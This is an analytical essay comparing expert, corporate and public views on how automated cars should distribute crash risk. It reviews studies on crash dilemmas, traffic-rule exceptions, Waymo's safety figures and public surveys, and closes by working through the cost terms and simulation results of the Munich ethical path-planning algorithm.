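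Two experts also gave practical reasons for steering towards one person rather than a group. One argued that a group's movements are harder to predict, so the car can be more confident of the result if it steers towards the individual. Unlike counting lives, this reasoning does not always spare the group. Five adults waiting at a bus stop may be easier to predict than one child chasing a ball, and a car that chose only by predictability would then steer towards the adults.

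The experts who put road rules first mostly worried about what would follow from allowing an exception. One said that telling a car to stay in its lane is a clear instruction, but a programmer who starts listing the circumstances in which it may leave would "soon run out of lists". Another would program the car to hit whichever pedestrian was on the wrong side of the road. A critic objected that the notion of a wrong side "strips people of their own public space".

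Responsibility mattered most in the boulder case. Eight experts would not let the car swerve onto the pavement however many people it was carrying, because its occupants had chosen to travel and the pedestrian had no part in that choice. One applied this even to children, arguing that their parents had accepted the danger for them. That stretches the argument a long way, because accepting the ordinary risks of a journey is different from agreeing that the car may sacrifice you, and a child whose parents chose the car has not agreed to either.

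The five experts who mentioned character wanted to know whether someone was a good person or would be missed, though a car has no way of knowing a stranger's character. One would hit Charles Manson rather than Nelson Mandela. Few experts took this view, even though they were asked what they would like to know about the two strangers in the first crash, a question that encourages such answers by suggesting that something about the strangers should matter.

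Milford and colleagues describe the six who avoided answering as evasive or deflective, but some of them made good points. One wanted the car to consider several principles and how it distributed risk. Another objected that braking and steering are continuous, so the car has more than two options. Both objections resemble those of Geisslinger and colleagues. Every outcome in the two crashes was certain, so an engineer who thinks about driving in terms of probabilities had no way to answer in those terms.

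The interviews cannot show which reasons matter most to engineers, because each expert heard different versions of the story. An expert who never heard a version with a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road had less reason to mention traffic rules. The boulder case also nearly always came second, after the experts had defended one answer.

### Protecting the passengers

Only three of the 46 experts insisted that the car protect its occupants first. One reasoned that society accepts self-preservation in human drivers and should accept the same from an automated car. Another had heard from several companies that their highest priority was the occupants' survival.

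That second-hand report resembles a well-known remark from 2016, when a Mercedes-Benz executive announced that the company's cars would put their passengers' lives ahead of those of other road users. According to Freewheeling, the remark drew a swift backlash and Mercedes-Benz retracted it a week later. Milford and colleagues cited it in 2025 as the company's position without mentioning the retraction. The retracted remark is poor evidence of how Mercedes-Benz now programs its cars.

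Hölzer, a Mercedes-Benz employee, argues in an academic article, not a company statement, that braking should be the default. In the boulder case, braking would spare the pedestrian but leave the passenger in danger, the opposite of what the executive had announced.

Milford and colleagues see Google's patent on lane position as another sign that companies favour their own passengers, but Goodall noted that the patented method also lets a car leave extra room for more vulnerable road users.

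The clearest priority that Martinho and colleagues found in a company report came from Nuro, which designed a small delivery vehicle with no driver or passengers. Nuro wrote that in an unavoidable collision, the vehicle could put people, other road users and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. This promise was easy to make because the vehicle carries goods such as groceries and dry cleaning. A robotaxi company making the same promise would be telling its customers that their safety might come second.

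### Overtaking a cyclist

Experts may treat rules differently when nobody is certain to die. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Twelve were from universities and six from industry, and most were in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain.

The researchers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a movement, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reasons. These included safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local customs and emissions. One expert said that a car that prioritized zero risk might never move.

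The experts then watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car will arrive on time if it keeps its speed, but it comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. It cannot legally cross the solid double yellow line into the empty opposite lane.

Several experts thought that the car should cross the double line and overtake the cyclist. They argued that staying behind would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and make the cyclist uncomfortable, and could even be less safe. The only expert who said the car should stay behind was also the only one with a background in the legal side of automated driving. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts regarded safety as non-negotiable and traffic law as conditional. In a path planner, the double line would then be a weighted consideration instead of a hard constraint.

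This attitude to rules is much looser than that of the ten experts who relied on them in the crash dilemmas, probably partly because the opposite lane was empty, whereas the crash dilemmas had a pedestrian on the pavement. The questions also differed. Suryana and colleagues asked what would happen next and why, so the results include opinions about what should happen only from experts who volunteered them. Others predicted that a human driver would take control and overtake, which a passenger in a robotaxi can't do.

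Safety also cannot be strictly non-negotiable if overtaking adds any risk. Suppose the car would normally travel at 50 km/h and the cyclist is riding at 25 km/h. Each kilometre behind the cyclist then delays the passenger by 72 seconds. A planner that treats 2 million seconds of delay as equal to one injury, like the one in the parked van example, would overtake to avoid following for a kilometre if overtaking raised the chance of an injury by less than 36 in a million. An expert who believes that overtaking is also safer than following avoids this trade-off, but only if that is true on the road in question.

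### Designing a car that is never at fault

Companies tend to write about liability, whereas the engineers spoke of responsibility. Martinho and colleagues found that companies favoured designs that kept their legal risk low. Honda wanted the law to settle in advance who is responsible for an accident. BMW proposed a recorder like those in aircraft, to help divide responsibility between the driver and the machine. Nissan warned its investors that automated driving might raise questions about carmakers' responsibility.

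Mobileye, then part of Intel, claimed that a car following its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules would never initiate a dangerous situation and so would never cause an accident. The rules, which Mobileye still uses, define mathematically what makes a situation dangerous and how each road user should respond. Under these rules, whoever fails to respond properly is responsible for the crash. An Intel report added that the car would always brake in time for a pedestrian, unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast".

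Fault is a moral consideration as well as a legal one, so a car that follows such rules weighs ethics explicitly, even though it doesn't rank people. The rules also need assumptions about how other people behave. Mobileye says in one document that a car passing a parked vehicle should go slowly enough to avoid a child who comes out from behind it. That speed depends on how fast the child might run.

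In a simplified example, the car's path is 1.5 metres from the edge of a parked van, and the car must stop by the time a child reaches that path. The car reacts instantly and can slow by 8 metres per second every second.

| Fastest running speed the designers assume | Time the car has to stop | Highest speed past the van |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres per second | 1 second | 29 km/h |
| 3 metres per second | 0.5 seconds | 14 km/h |
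| 12 metres per second (a top sprinter) | 0.125 seconds | 3.6 km/h |

If designers assume that a child runs at no more than 3 metres per second, the car may hit a child who runs faster, but under the rules it would not be at fault. If they allow for the fastest a person could run, the car would have to pass every parked van at walking pace. Designers who choose a speed in between are trading delay against injury, just as they would by setting weights in a cost function. The promise never to cause an accident also leaves open how the car should act when someone else causes one, such as when a truck swerves into its lane.

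Liability could also push companies to keep a car in its lane in a crash dilemma, whether or not that is the better choice. Martinho and colleagues describe a 2019 argument by Wu about a car that could swerve to reduce the number of deaths. If it swerves, a court might find that the manufacturer intentionally targeted the people it hit, and award punitive damages on top of compensation. If it stays on course and kills more people, the manufacturer might owe only compensation. Martinho and colleagues caution that this simplifies the law.

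### Safety totals and what outsiders can see

Waymo's leaders have recently spoken more openly about deaths, but in terms of overall safety. At a conference in October 2025, the journalist Kirsten Korosec asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, about a fatal robotaxi crash. Mawakana said that society would ultimately accept such a death as part of the trade-off for safer roads, according to *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* (2025), Slashdot's summary of a TechCrunch report.

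Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticised Waymo for having a "plan" for a death that one of its cars causes. It argued that we should instead plan for a world in which no car kills anyone, whether or not a human is driving. This is a fair objection to treating road deaths as inevitable. In the meantime, a robotaxi that kills fewer people than human drivers do is an improvement, and Mawakana's claim is reasonable. But the claim concerns only the total number of deaths, and doesn't address whether passengers, pedestrians or cyclists should benefit most.

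Tesla also publishes overall accident rates. Its safety report, as Larsson and Jönelid cite it, gave one accident per 5 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per 0.5 million miles for the average American driver. The comparison favors Autopilot because a human driver supervises it and people use it mostly on highways, where there are fewer accidents per mile. The averages also don't show who was hurt. Tesla's clearest statement on values is still Elluswamy's argument that a car learns them from human driving better than engineers can write them down.

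It is harder to find out how companies divide risk between groups. None of the reports that Martinho and colleagues examined addressed fairness, non-discrimination or justice. The reports date from 2020 or earlier, and a company may consider fairness without using the word. But deciding where a car should drive between a cyclist and a truck is partly a question of fairness, and the reports did not explain how any of the 29 companies decided it.

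Engineers and designers may also disagree about who needs such information. In the Swedish interviews, the two groups agreed most about safety and differed most about transparency. One engineer said the vehicle needs to be certified and "the end user does not need to know how it works". The designers thought people can't trust a car without some explanation of its decisions. They also wanted to see it perform well in public use first, and one designer wanted about a year of this. The engineers were more willing to trust the car once it had passed its tests.

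The engineers' position still allows explicit ethical weights. A passenger may have no use for a number that compares an injury to a cyclist with an injury to someone in the car, but whoever certifies the car could check it. If the designers are right, the company would also have to explain that number to passengers.

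## Where engineers and the public agree and differ

Researchers have mostly surveyed the public about which victims a car should spare, but have interviewed a few dozen experts about their reasoning. Any apparent disagreement between the two groups may therefore come from the difference in method. In one project, researchers asked both groups the same questions, but these covered safety, rules and responsibility rather than whom a car should hit. Other studies examine the more basic question of whether people hold a machine to the same standard as a human driver.

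### The same crash with a human driver and an automated car

*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) reports two German experiments about crashes that had already happened. A vehicle on a single-lane road meets an obstacle and one, two or five pedestrians, and can't stop or steer around them. It either hits the obstacle, killing the person in the vehicle, or hits the pedestrians. The researchers told some participants that a person was driving and others that the car drove itself. Participants rated each action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

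In the first experiment, 360 people rated the human driver's actions 3.64 on average and the automated car's 3.18. In the second, 755 people from an online panel gave average ratings of 3.39 and 2.86. The automated car scored lower whoever died. When it sacrificed its passenger to save five pedestrians, the second group gave it 3.71, slightly less than the 3.79 they gave a human driver who died to save one pedestrian.

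The vehicle's action still affected the rating more than whether a human or a machine was driving. In the second experiment, sacrificing the person inside instead of the pedestrians raised the rating by 1.21 points, while the gap between human and machine drivers was 0.53. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.35 for the action and 0.06 for the type of driver.

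A third group in that experiment read about a car controlled by an intelligent system called "Alina". They rated its actions 3.11 on average, which closed almost half the gap. The car behaved exactly as before, so a company might win more lenient judgements of its cars' crashes without improving how the cars make decisions.

Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, found much less difference between how people judge human drivers and self-driving cars. They put 184 people into virtual-reality scenes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Each participant saw either human-driven or automated cars, watched a car veer towards one group and then towards another, and chose the more acceptable action. The type of driver made no statistically significant difference to these choices.

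In a second study, 368 people watched short animations online and judged human drivers and automated cars slightly differently. Those who saw the scene from the viewpoint of a pedestrian in the car's path accepted a human driver swerving into one bystander only if this saved at least three people, but accepted it from an automated car if it saved two. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people want automated cars to minimise harm somewhat more strictly than human drivers. The evidence is modest, because it depends on a particular combination of viewpoint, driver and number of victims, and the larger of the two German experiments found no such difference.

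The two sets of results are compatible. Kallioinen and colleagues asked which of two actions was better, while the later experiments asked how good each action was. If people rate an automated car lower by the same amount whatever it does, their ranking of its options stays the same. A designer choosing ethical weights needs the ranking, while the lower ratings help predict how people will react after a crash. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko found no such difference in their star ratings, but many of their participants answered carelessly, which could have hidden a difference of this size.

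### Whether a machine decides to kill

For *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) asked experts whether a life-or-death choice made by an automated car differs from one made by a person. The answers come from the same 46 interviews as the study of crash dilemmas.

Sixteen experts attributed the car's decision to something outside it, such as its designers or training data. One compared the car to a lion, which nobody considers ethical or unethical when it kills someone. Others thought the car did decide, but in the wrong way, because it had no empathy or gut feeling. The paper's title comes from an expert who found the idea of a machine with a moral compass "just weird".

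Several preferred the machine's decision, at least once the technology had improved. One argued that a driver's split-second response is a reflex rather than a decision. Another pointed out that an operator can change how every car drives past a school overnight, while changing human drivers' habits might take 40 years. Some would prefer the machine only if they could find out how it reached its decisions.

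Milford and colleagues see a contradiction in experts saying both that programmers make the decisions and that nobody can trace them. Both claims can be true of a driving system that uses machine learning, because engineers can be responsible for how they trained it without being able to explain why it swerved in a particular case.

Some experts also disliked every car making the same choice. One thought it was good that human drivers would each decide differently in a dilemma. Milford and colleagues reply that without emotion, variety would have to come from pure randomness, which they consider ethically problematic. But the expert's worry makes more sense across a fleet, because a million cars sharing one policy would put the extra risk on the same group every time, whereas the harm is spread among different groups if human drivers differ in whom they put at risk.

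Two experts gave reasons for judging the machine more strictly. One said that a car with more information and more forethought should meet "a higher standard". The other saw a kind of intent in a response prepared beforehand. The paper on the German experiments suggests a similar explanation for its participants' lower ratings: people may excuse a driver who had no time to think, but suspect bad intent behind a car's programmed response. Neither study tested this explanation, but Goodall gave the same reason for expecting more of designers than of drivers.

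### How safe a car has to be

For *Driverless Futures?* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues asked 4,860 people in Britain, 1,890 in the United States and 80 experts many of the same questions between October 2021 and March 2022. When asked how safe automated cars should be, 61% of people in Britain wanted them to be much safer than the safest human driver or never to cause a serious collision. Only 18% would accept the safety of an average driver or said that it didn't matter.

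On average, the experts required less safety than the public did. Some experts the team had interviewed earlier believed strongly that even a marginal gain in safety would justify using the technology. Among the public, the people keenest on the technology tended to demand more safety, so enthusiasm doesn't explain the experts' lower bar. Of the members of the public who asked for little safety, 76% said they would be uncomfortable riding in an automated car, so many of them seem to have rejected the technology altogether.

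The best current evidence on robotaxi safety comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
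| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 48% |

The first figure represents about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could produce a count as low as 3 even if the true expected number were as high as 9, which would still be 84% below the human figure. The company did the analysis itself, but the crash reports it used are public. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the figures provide little evidence about safety on country roads.

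These results easily meet the standard of anyone who wants a car to be safer than the average driver. They may also satisfy most of the British public. If the safest human drivers had a fifth of the average rate of serious crashes (an invented figure), Waymo's rate, about a twentieth of the average, would be a quarter of theirs. The count ignores fault, so it can't show whether Waymo meets the strictest standard, never causing a serious collision. The disagreement about safety matters more for a new company whose cars are, say, 20% safer than average drivers, because some of the experts would allow those cars on the road but most of the public would not.

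Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all have far fewer injury crashes with Waymo's cars than they would with human drivers, so the company's gains have not come from moving risk onto vulnerable road users. These reductions don't show whether a different driving style would have protected cyclists as much as pedestrians.

### Reactions to particular incidents

People can react strongly when self-driving cars fail, even if the cars have a good safety record. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation left traffic signals dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes requested confirmation from a remote team before proceeding. The requests arrived faster than the team could answer, and cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. A city supervisor called for a hearing. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet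 Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) points out that no Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt, while about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with humans at the wheel, without making the news.

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, regards this as a double standard that leads to deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. His argument has some merit, but the comparison is between one company's cars in one city and every driver in the country. The blackout also exposed a kind of failure that crash rates don't measure. Cars that share software and a support team can all stop at once for the same reason, which human drivers rarely do.

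It is less clear whether such incidents change public opinion for long. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, possibly the first pedestrian death involving automated driving technology. Yet in surveys that Tennant and colleagues compared, the British public became slightly more comfortable with automated cars between 2016 and 2018–19, then less comfortable by 2021. The crash may have affected opinion less in Britain than in Arizona.

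In 2021, 24% of people in Britain said they would be comfortable riding in an automated car and 58% said they would be uncomfortable. In April 2026, the polling company Opinium found that 28% would be likely to use a driverless vehicle to get to a medical appointment, and the same share to get to an airport. Younger people were more open. The questions are too different to measure a trend, but after five years of robotaxi service abroad, most people in Britain are evidently still not enthusiastic.

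### The same questions put to both groups

Of the 80 experts in the survey by Tennant and colleagues, 37 worked on developing self-driving technology, and others were regulators, social scientists or interested observers. The researchers invited 48 directly and found the other 32 on Reddit forums. About 73 answered the detailed questions, so chance alone could shift a percentage by around 11 points either way. Several of the differences between the experts and the public are much larger than that.

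| Statement | Experts who agree | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars should stick to the formal rules of the road in all situations | 36% | 70% | 67% |
| They should be allowed to break the formal rules in some situations | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| They will be limited because they lack human common sense | 31% | 60% | 53% |
| Companies must be able to explain what their cars did | 75% | 91% | 89% |
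| Regulators should be able to ban similar cars after a collision | 42% | 69% | 56% |
| We have to accept that there will always be some road casualties | 46% | 67% | 69% |

(For the first and last statements, the report's summary gives British figures ten points higher than its main text, which the table follows.)

Engineers and the public disagree about whether a self-driving car should ever break traffic rules, even when asked identical questions. This matches the interviews by Suryana and colleagues, in which several experts wanted a car to cross a double line to overtake a cyclist. The public also applies a different standard to machines than to people. In Britain, 42% agreed that human drivers sometimes need to break the rules, but only 17% would let an automated car do so.

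Part of this disagreement may be about facts rather than values. Most of the public think that automated cars lack common sense, but most experts don't. Someone who believes this has good reason to want the cars to follow the rules exactly. If experience with robotaxis convinced people that the cars do have common sense, some of those people might become less strict about the rules.

The two groups are closer on explanation. Three-quarters of the experts agreed that companies must be able to explain their cars' actions, and about nine in ten people in all three samples wanted investigators to have access to crash data. Few of the experts surveyed thought that a good enough safety record makes full explanation unnecessary, though some experts had argued this in earlier interviews.

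### Comparing answers about crash dilemmas

Tennant and colleagues did not report a question about whom a car should hit, so for crash dilemmas we have to compare surveys of the public with interviews of experts. The agreement on saving more lives is the most secure, because it appears with both methods. Ratings in the German experiments rose with the number of people saved, as did approval in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues. Most experts who discussed numbers in the dilemma interviews by Milford and colleagues also leaned towards saving more people.

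The groups gave different answers about driving onto the pavement, but the difference could come entirely from the scenarios they considered. Participants in the virtual-reality study were choosing between pedestrians, and they preferred a car to endanger one person on the pavement instead of two on the road, with an estimated probability of 0.84. Several experts were considering a car whose own passengers were in danger, and they would never let it leave the road and endanger a pedestrian, however many people it was carrying.

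Few engineers or members of the public want a car to protect its passengers regardless of the harm to others. When one life was at stake on each side, participants in the second German experiment rated killing the person inside at 3.50 and killing the pedestrian at 2.86. People's answers depend on the danger and on where they imagine themselves. Almost everyone in the virtual-reality study preferred that a car hit a parked van rather than two pedestrians, but participants split almost evenly when the alternative was driving off a cliff. Those who saw the cliff scene as passengers were much less willing to go over the edge than those who saw it as observers.

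It is hard to say whether experts are more selfless than the public. Only three of the 46 experts insisted on putting the occupants first, but the experts were answering as people who might program a car. Members of the public became protective of passengers when Bonnefon and colleagues asked which car they would buy. Milford and colleagues don't report asking the experts that question, and the experts might well have given the same answer.

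Neither experts nor the public show much support for using sex or social status to decide whom a car endangers when they are free to reject those criteria. Few experts wanted to judge anyone's character, and large majorities of the public chose equal treatment when a survey offered it. Views on age are harder to compare because the experts could raise any consideration they liked, while participants in one virtual-reality scene had no option to ignore age. The car in that scene had to endanger either a child and an adult or three adults, and participants tended to favour endangering the three adults.

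The effect of research method is clearest on the question of responsibility. Some experts argued that people who travel by car accept a risk that pedestrians have not. Survey respondents who can only choose between two groups of victims cannot make that argument, so its absence from the public's results does not show that the public rejects it.

Tennant and colleagues found a large difference between the public and experts on responsibility after a crash. In Britain, 71% of the public thought that the occupants of an automated car should have the same responsibilities as the occupants of an ordinary car, compared with 30% of the experts.

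The public also probably does not care more about crash dilemmas than engineers do. The Moral Machine was a game about dilemmas, so its millions of visitors are weak evidence of such a difference. When Tennant and colleagues asked people in Britain what first came to mind about self-driving vehicles, 44% expressed concerns about safety. The researchers sorted people's reasons for or against the technology into topics such as safety, control, reliability, usefulness and jobs. They had no separate topic for choosing who is harmed in a crash, though a few comments about this may have been counted under safety. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* likewise reports that hopes and, more often, worries about safety dominated people's answers.

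Interviews with non-experts give a similar impression. In *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers in the United States. They asked about morally difficult moments on the road, but the drivers also talked about lost jobs, human contact and who would help a passenger threatened by another passenger. One driver said the fair outcome was the one that caused the least total harm. Nine drivers can't represent the public, but their answers suggest that ordinary people have concerns beyond which of two victims a car should spare.

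### Probabilities, liability and sensors

In Krügel and Uhl's experiments, ordinary people weighed the severity of a crash against its probability when a question included both. This counts against the explanation that engineers and the public differ because engineers think in probabilities while the public imagines particular victims. The experts were also less likely than the public to accept that there will always be road casualties, perhaps because they expect the technology to prevent most of them.

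Fear of liability explains some of the experts' answers better than others. People who might be held responsible for a crash have a reason to oppose letting regulators ban similar cars, and fewer experts than members of the public supported giving regulators that power. But fear of liability should also make experts cautious about letting cars break traffic law, and they were much more willing than the public to allow it. It should also make them want occupants to keep some responsibility, yet only 18% of those who develop the technology wanted occupants to have the usual responsibilities.

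Engineers' knowledge of sensors is a good explanation for their doubts about crash dilemmas. The engineer Raj Rajkumar told Scientific American that a car plans from data such as speed, distance and road conditions, and that the main challenge is to process that data fast enough to avoid danger. He doubted that the car would end up deciding who lives. Engineers also reject choosing victims by sex or status, but their knowledge of sensors isn't needed to explain this, because most of the public reject it too, even when a survey tells them exactly who is in the road.

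Under all three explanations, developers should also answer differently from other experts. Tennant and colleagues only occasionally found large differences between the 37 developers and the other 43 experts. They could have missed moderate differences with groups that small, but engineering experience does not seem to explain most of the gap between the experts and the public.

Slotkin suggests that nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare a machine with an idealised version of themselves. This could explain why a car that is safer than the average driver fails to impress them. It can't fully explain the British answers, because 61% wanted a car safer than the survey's option of "as safe as the safest human driver", which even someone who believed they were the best driver could have chosen. The idea that forethought raises the standard fits these answers better,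 because a company has years to find and fix a fault in its software, while a tired driver makes a mistake in a moment.

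## How ethical weights are written into a path planner

A path planner can follow an ethical preference, such as protecting cyclists or saving the greater number, only once someone has expressed it mathematically. One of the most detailed attempts comes from the Technical University of Munich. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) describe a planner that combines five principles: low overall risk, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. They also published the code. Their 2022 preprint of the same title sets out the formulas. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), corrects one of them and gives figures for the results.

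### From sampled paths to each person's risk

The planner first generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds. A neural network predicts the most likely route of every other road user, with a spread of probabilities around it. The planner then estimates the probability of a collision for each path by comparing that spread with the space the car would occupy at each moment.

It also needs to know how bad the collision would be. For a crash between road users A and B, it calculates how much A's velocity would change:

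Δv(A) = [m(B) ÷ (m(A) + m(B))] × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the relative speed of the two road users, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter one. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 18 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. Their relative speed is 18 km/h, so the cyclist's speed changes by 17 km/h and the car's by 1 km/h.

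A second formula converts this change into harm, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability of a serious or worse injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, with one set for people in vehicles and another for people without a vehicle body around them. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw data, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than the same hit on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so the researchers made the two sides equal. The model does not account for property damage, age or sex.

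At each moment along a path, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision with a road user by the harm it would cause, and it takes the highest result as that person's risk for the path. It doesn't add the results together, because that would count one possible collision many times.

### Limits before weights

The planner then sorts the paths into four levels. The lowest contains paths the car physically cannot follow. Above it are paths that lead to a predicted collision, then paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and finally valid paths. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any paths. It scores valid paths on risk, comfort and progress, but if there are none, it chooses on risk alone.

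The planner can therefore accept more risk to save time only while the risk stays below the limit. Geisslinger gives the example of a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the planner overtakes, because the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the added risk. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, it stays behind the scooter, although nobody wrote a rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead, because if it looks only one second ahead, it may start to overtake before it can detect the danger.

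### The four cost terms

The risk part of each remaining path's score has four terms. In the formulas below, R is one road user's risk and n is the number of road users.

- **Average risk** = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n
- **Equality** = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over every pair of road users ÷ the number of pairs
- **Worst possible harm** = (the largest H)^γ
- **Responsibility** = (r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ) ÷ n

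Each of the first three has its own weight, and the planner subtracts the fourth using the weight for average risk:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × equality + w₃ × worst possible harm − w₁ × responsibility

Average risk is the utilitarian term. It counts everyone the same and is lowest when the total risk is lowest. A planner that used only this term can choose paths that many people would reject. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the first option gives one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, scored as 1, and puts another person at no risk. The second option gives each of them a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The planner would choose the first option because its average risk is lower, even though the second does better on the equality term because both people face the same risk.

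The term for worst possible harm ignores probability. Using this term alone, a planner would choose a path sure to cause harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over one with a 50% chance of the greatest harm to each. The other terms include small probabilities, so this one would normally outweigh them. The researchers therefore shrink it by raising it to a power, γ. With a γ of 10, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.001.

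The responsibility term reduces how much a person's risk counts if that person created the danger. Its value, r, runs from 0 to just under 1. If a cyclist who rides through a red light has an r of 0.5, the cyclist's risk counts half as much in the average. To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area each road user could physically and legally reach, and holds people responsible for collisions outside their own area. Drivers of motor vehicles always have a small r, because their vehicles' mass and speed create danger on the road. The researchers did not settle how large r should be for each violation.

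The preprint mistakenly divides the average by n but not the responsibility term. With three road users, the risk to anyone whose r is above one third then counts negatively, so these two terms reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that their choice of weight ruled this out. The dissertation calls the possibility a "substantial danger" and divides both terms by n, as in the list above, so that everyone's risk always counts.

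### A passenger, a cyclist and an oncoming driver

Suppose an automated car can pass a cyclist closely, or give the cyclist more room but pass nearer to an oncoming car. The risks below are invented, and the example leaves out the terms for worst possible harm, responsibility, comfort and delay.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Equality term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
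| Close pass | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.0037 | 0.0053 |
| Wide pass | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0040 | 0 |

A planner that uses only average risk picks the close pass, which has an average risk of 0.0037, over the wide pass, which has 0.0040. If the average keeps a weight of 1 and the equality term is added, the two paths score the same at an equality weight of 0.0625, and the planner picks the wide pass at any higher weight. These risks are far higher than any real planner should accept, but dividing them all by 1,000 would not change the 0.0625 threshold.

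The wide pass lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.005 and raises each of the other two by 0.003. A planner that chooses it gives risk to the cyclist at least 1.2 times as much weight as risk to the others. The equality term protects whoever is in the most danger, and the software contains no reference to cyclists. If the oncoming driver were on a motorcycle and faced the highest risk, the term would favour that driver instead.

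Either of the missing mechanisms could change the result. If the cyclist were half responsible for the danger, the planner would choose the wide pass only if the equality weight exceeded 0.22. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.005 would rule out the close pass even with no equality weight.

A high equality weight can make the planner choose a path that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.001, the cyclist 0.009 and the oncoming driver 0.003. A second path raises the passenger's risk to 0.003 and leaves the others unchanged. If equality and average risk both have a weight of 1, the weighted total is 0.0097 for the first path and 0.0090 for the second, so the planner picks the second. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With these formulas, it applies whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight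 on average risk. The preprint's simulations weighted all the principles equally, which is well above that threshold.

### Results in simulation

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing path planners. Some scenes came from recordings of real traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish version that minimised only the automated car's own risk and with a standard version that had no risk term. They left out responsibility because the other road users in these scenes follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

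For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey with 247 usable responses, mostly from men in their twenties. Each participant answered nine questions about how to divide probabilities and degrees of harm between two unnamed people. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for worst possible harm and 11.7% for equality. The weight for equality is about 0.22 times the weight for average risk, which is high enough for the planner to choose the wide pass in the cyclist example but too low for it to level down.

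The table adds up the harm, on the 0-to-1 scale, from all the simulated crashes. "Combined" is the planner with the survey's weights. The "everyone else" column includes vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Automated car | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
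| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The clearest result is that including a risk term at all reduced harm. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half as much harm as the one without a risk term, and people outside the car benefited as well as those inside.

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56% and raised harm in the automated car by 6%. Harm to other road users, calculated by subtracting the vulnerable group from "everyone else", rose from 3.16 to 4.23. That increase is about twice as large as the one for the automated car's occupants, so most of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles. Geisslinger, however, describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car.

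The planner that used only average risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users as the combined one, and slightly better overall. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore came from counting everyone's risk rather than from the terms for equality and worst harm. The three planners' total harm differs too little to rank them, since a single severe crash could reverse the order. The improvement for vulnerable road users is larger, but still equals only about two crashes with the greatest possible harm. In the preprint's simulations with equal weights, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car.

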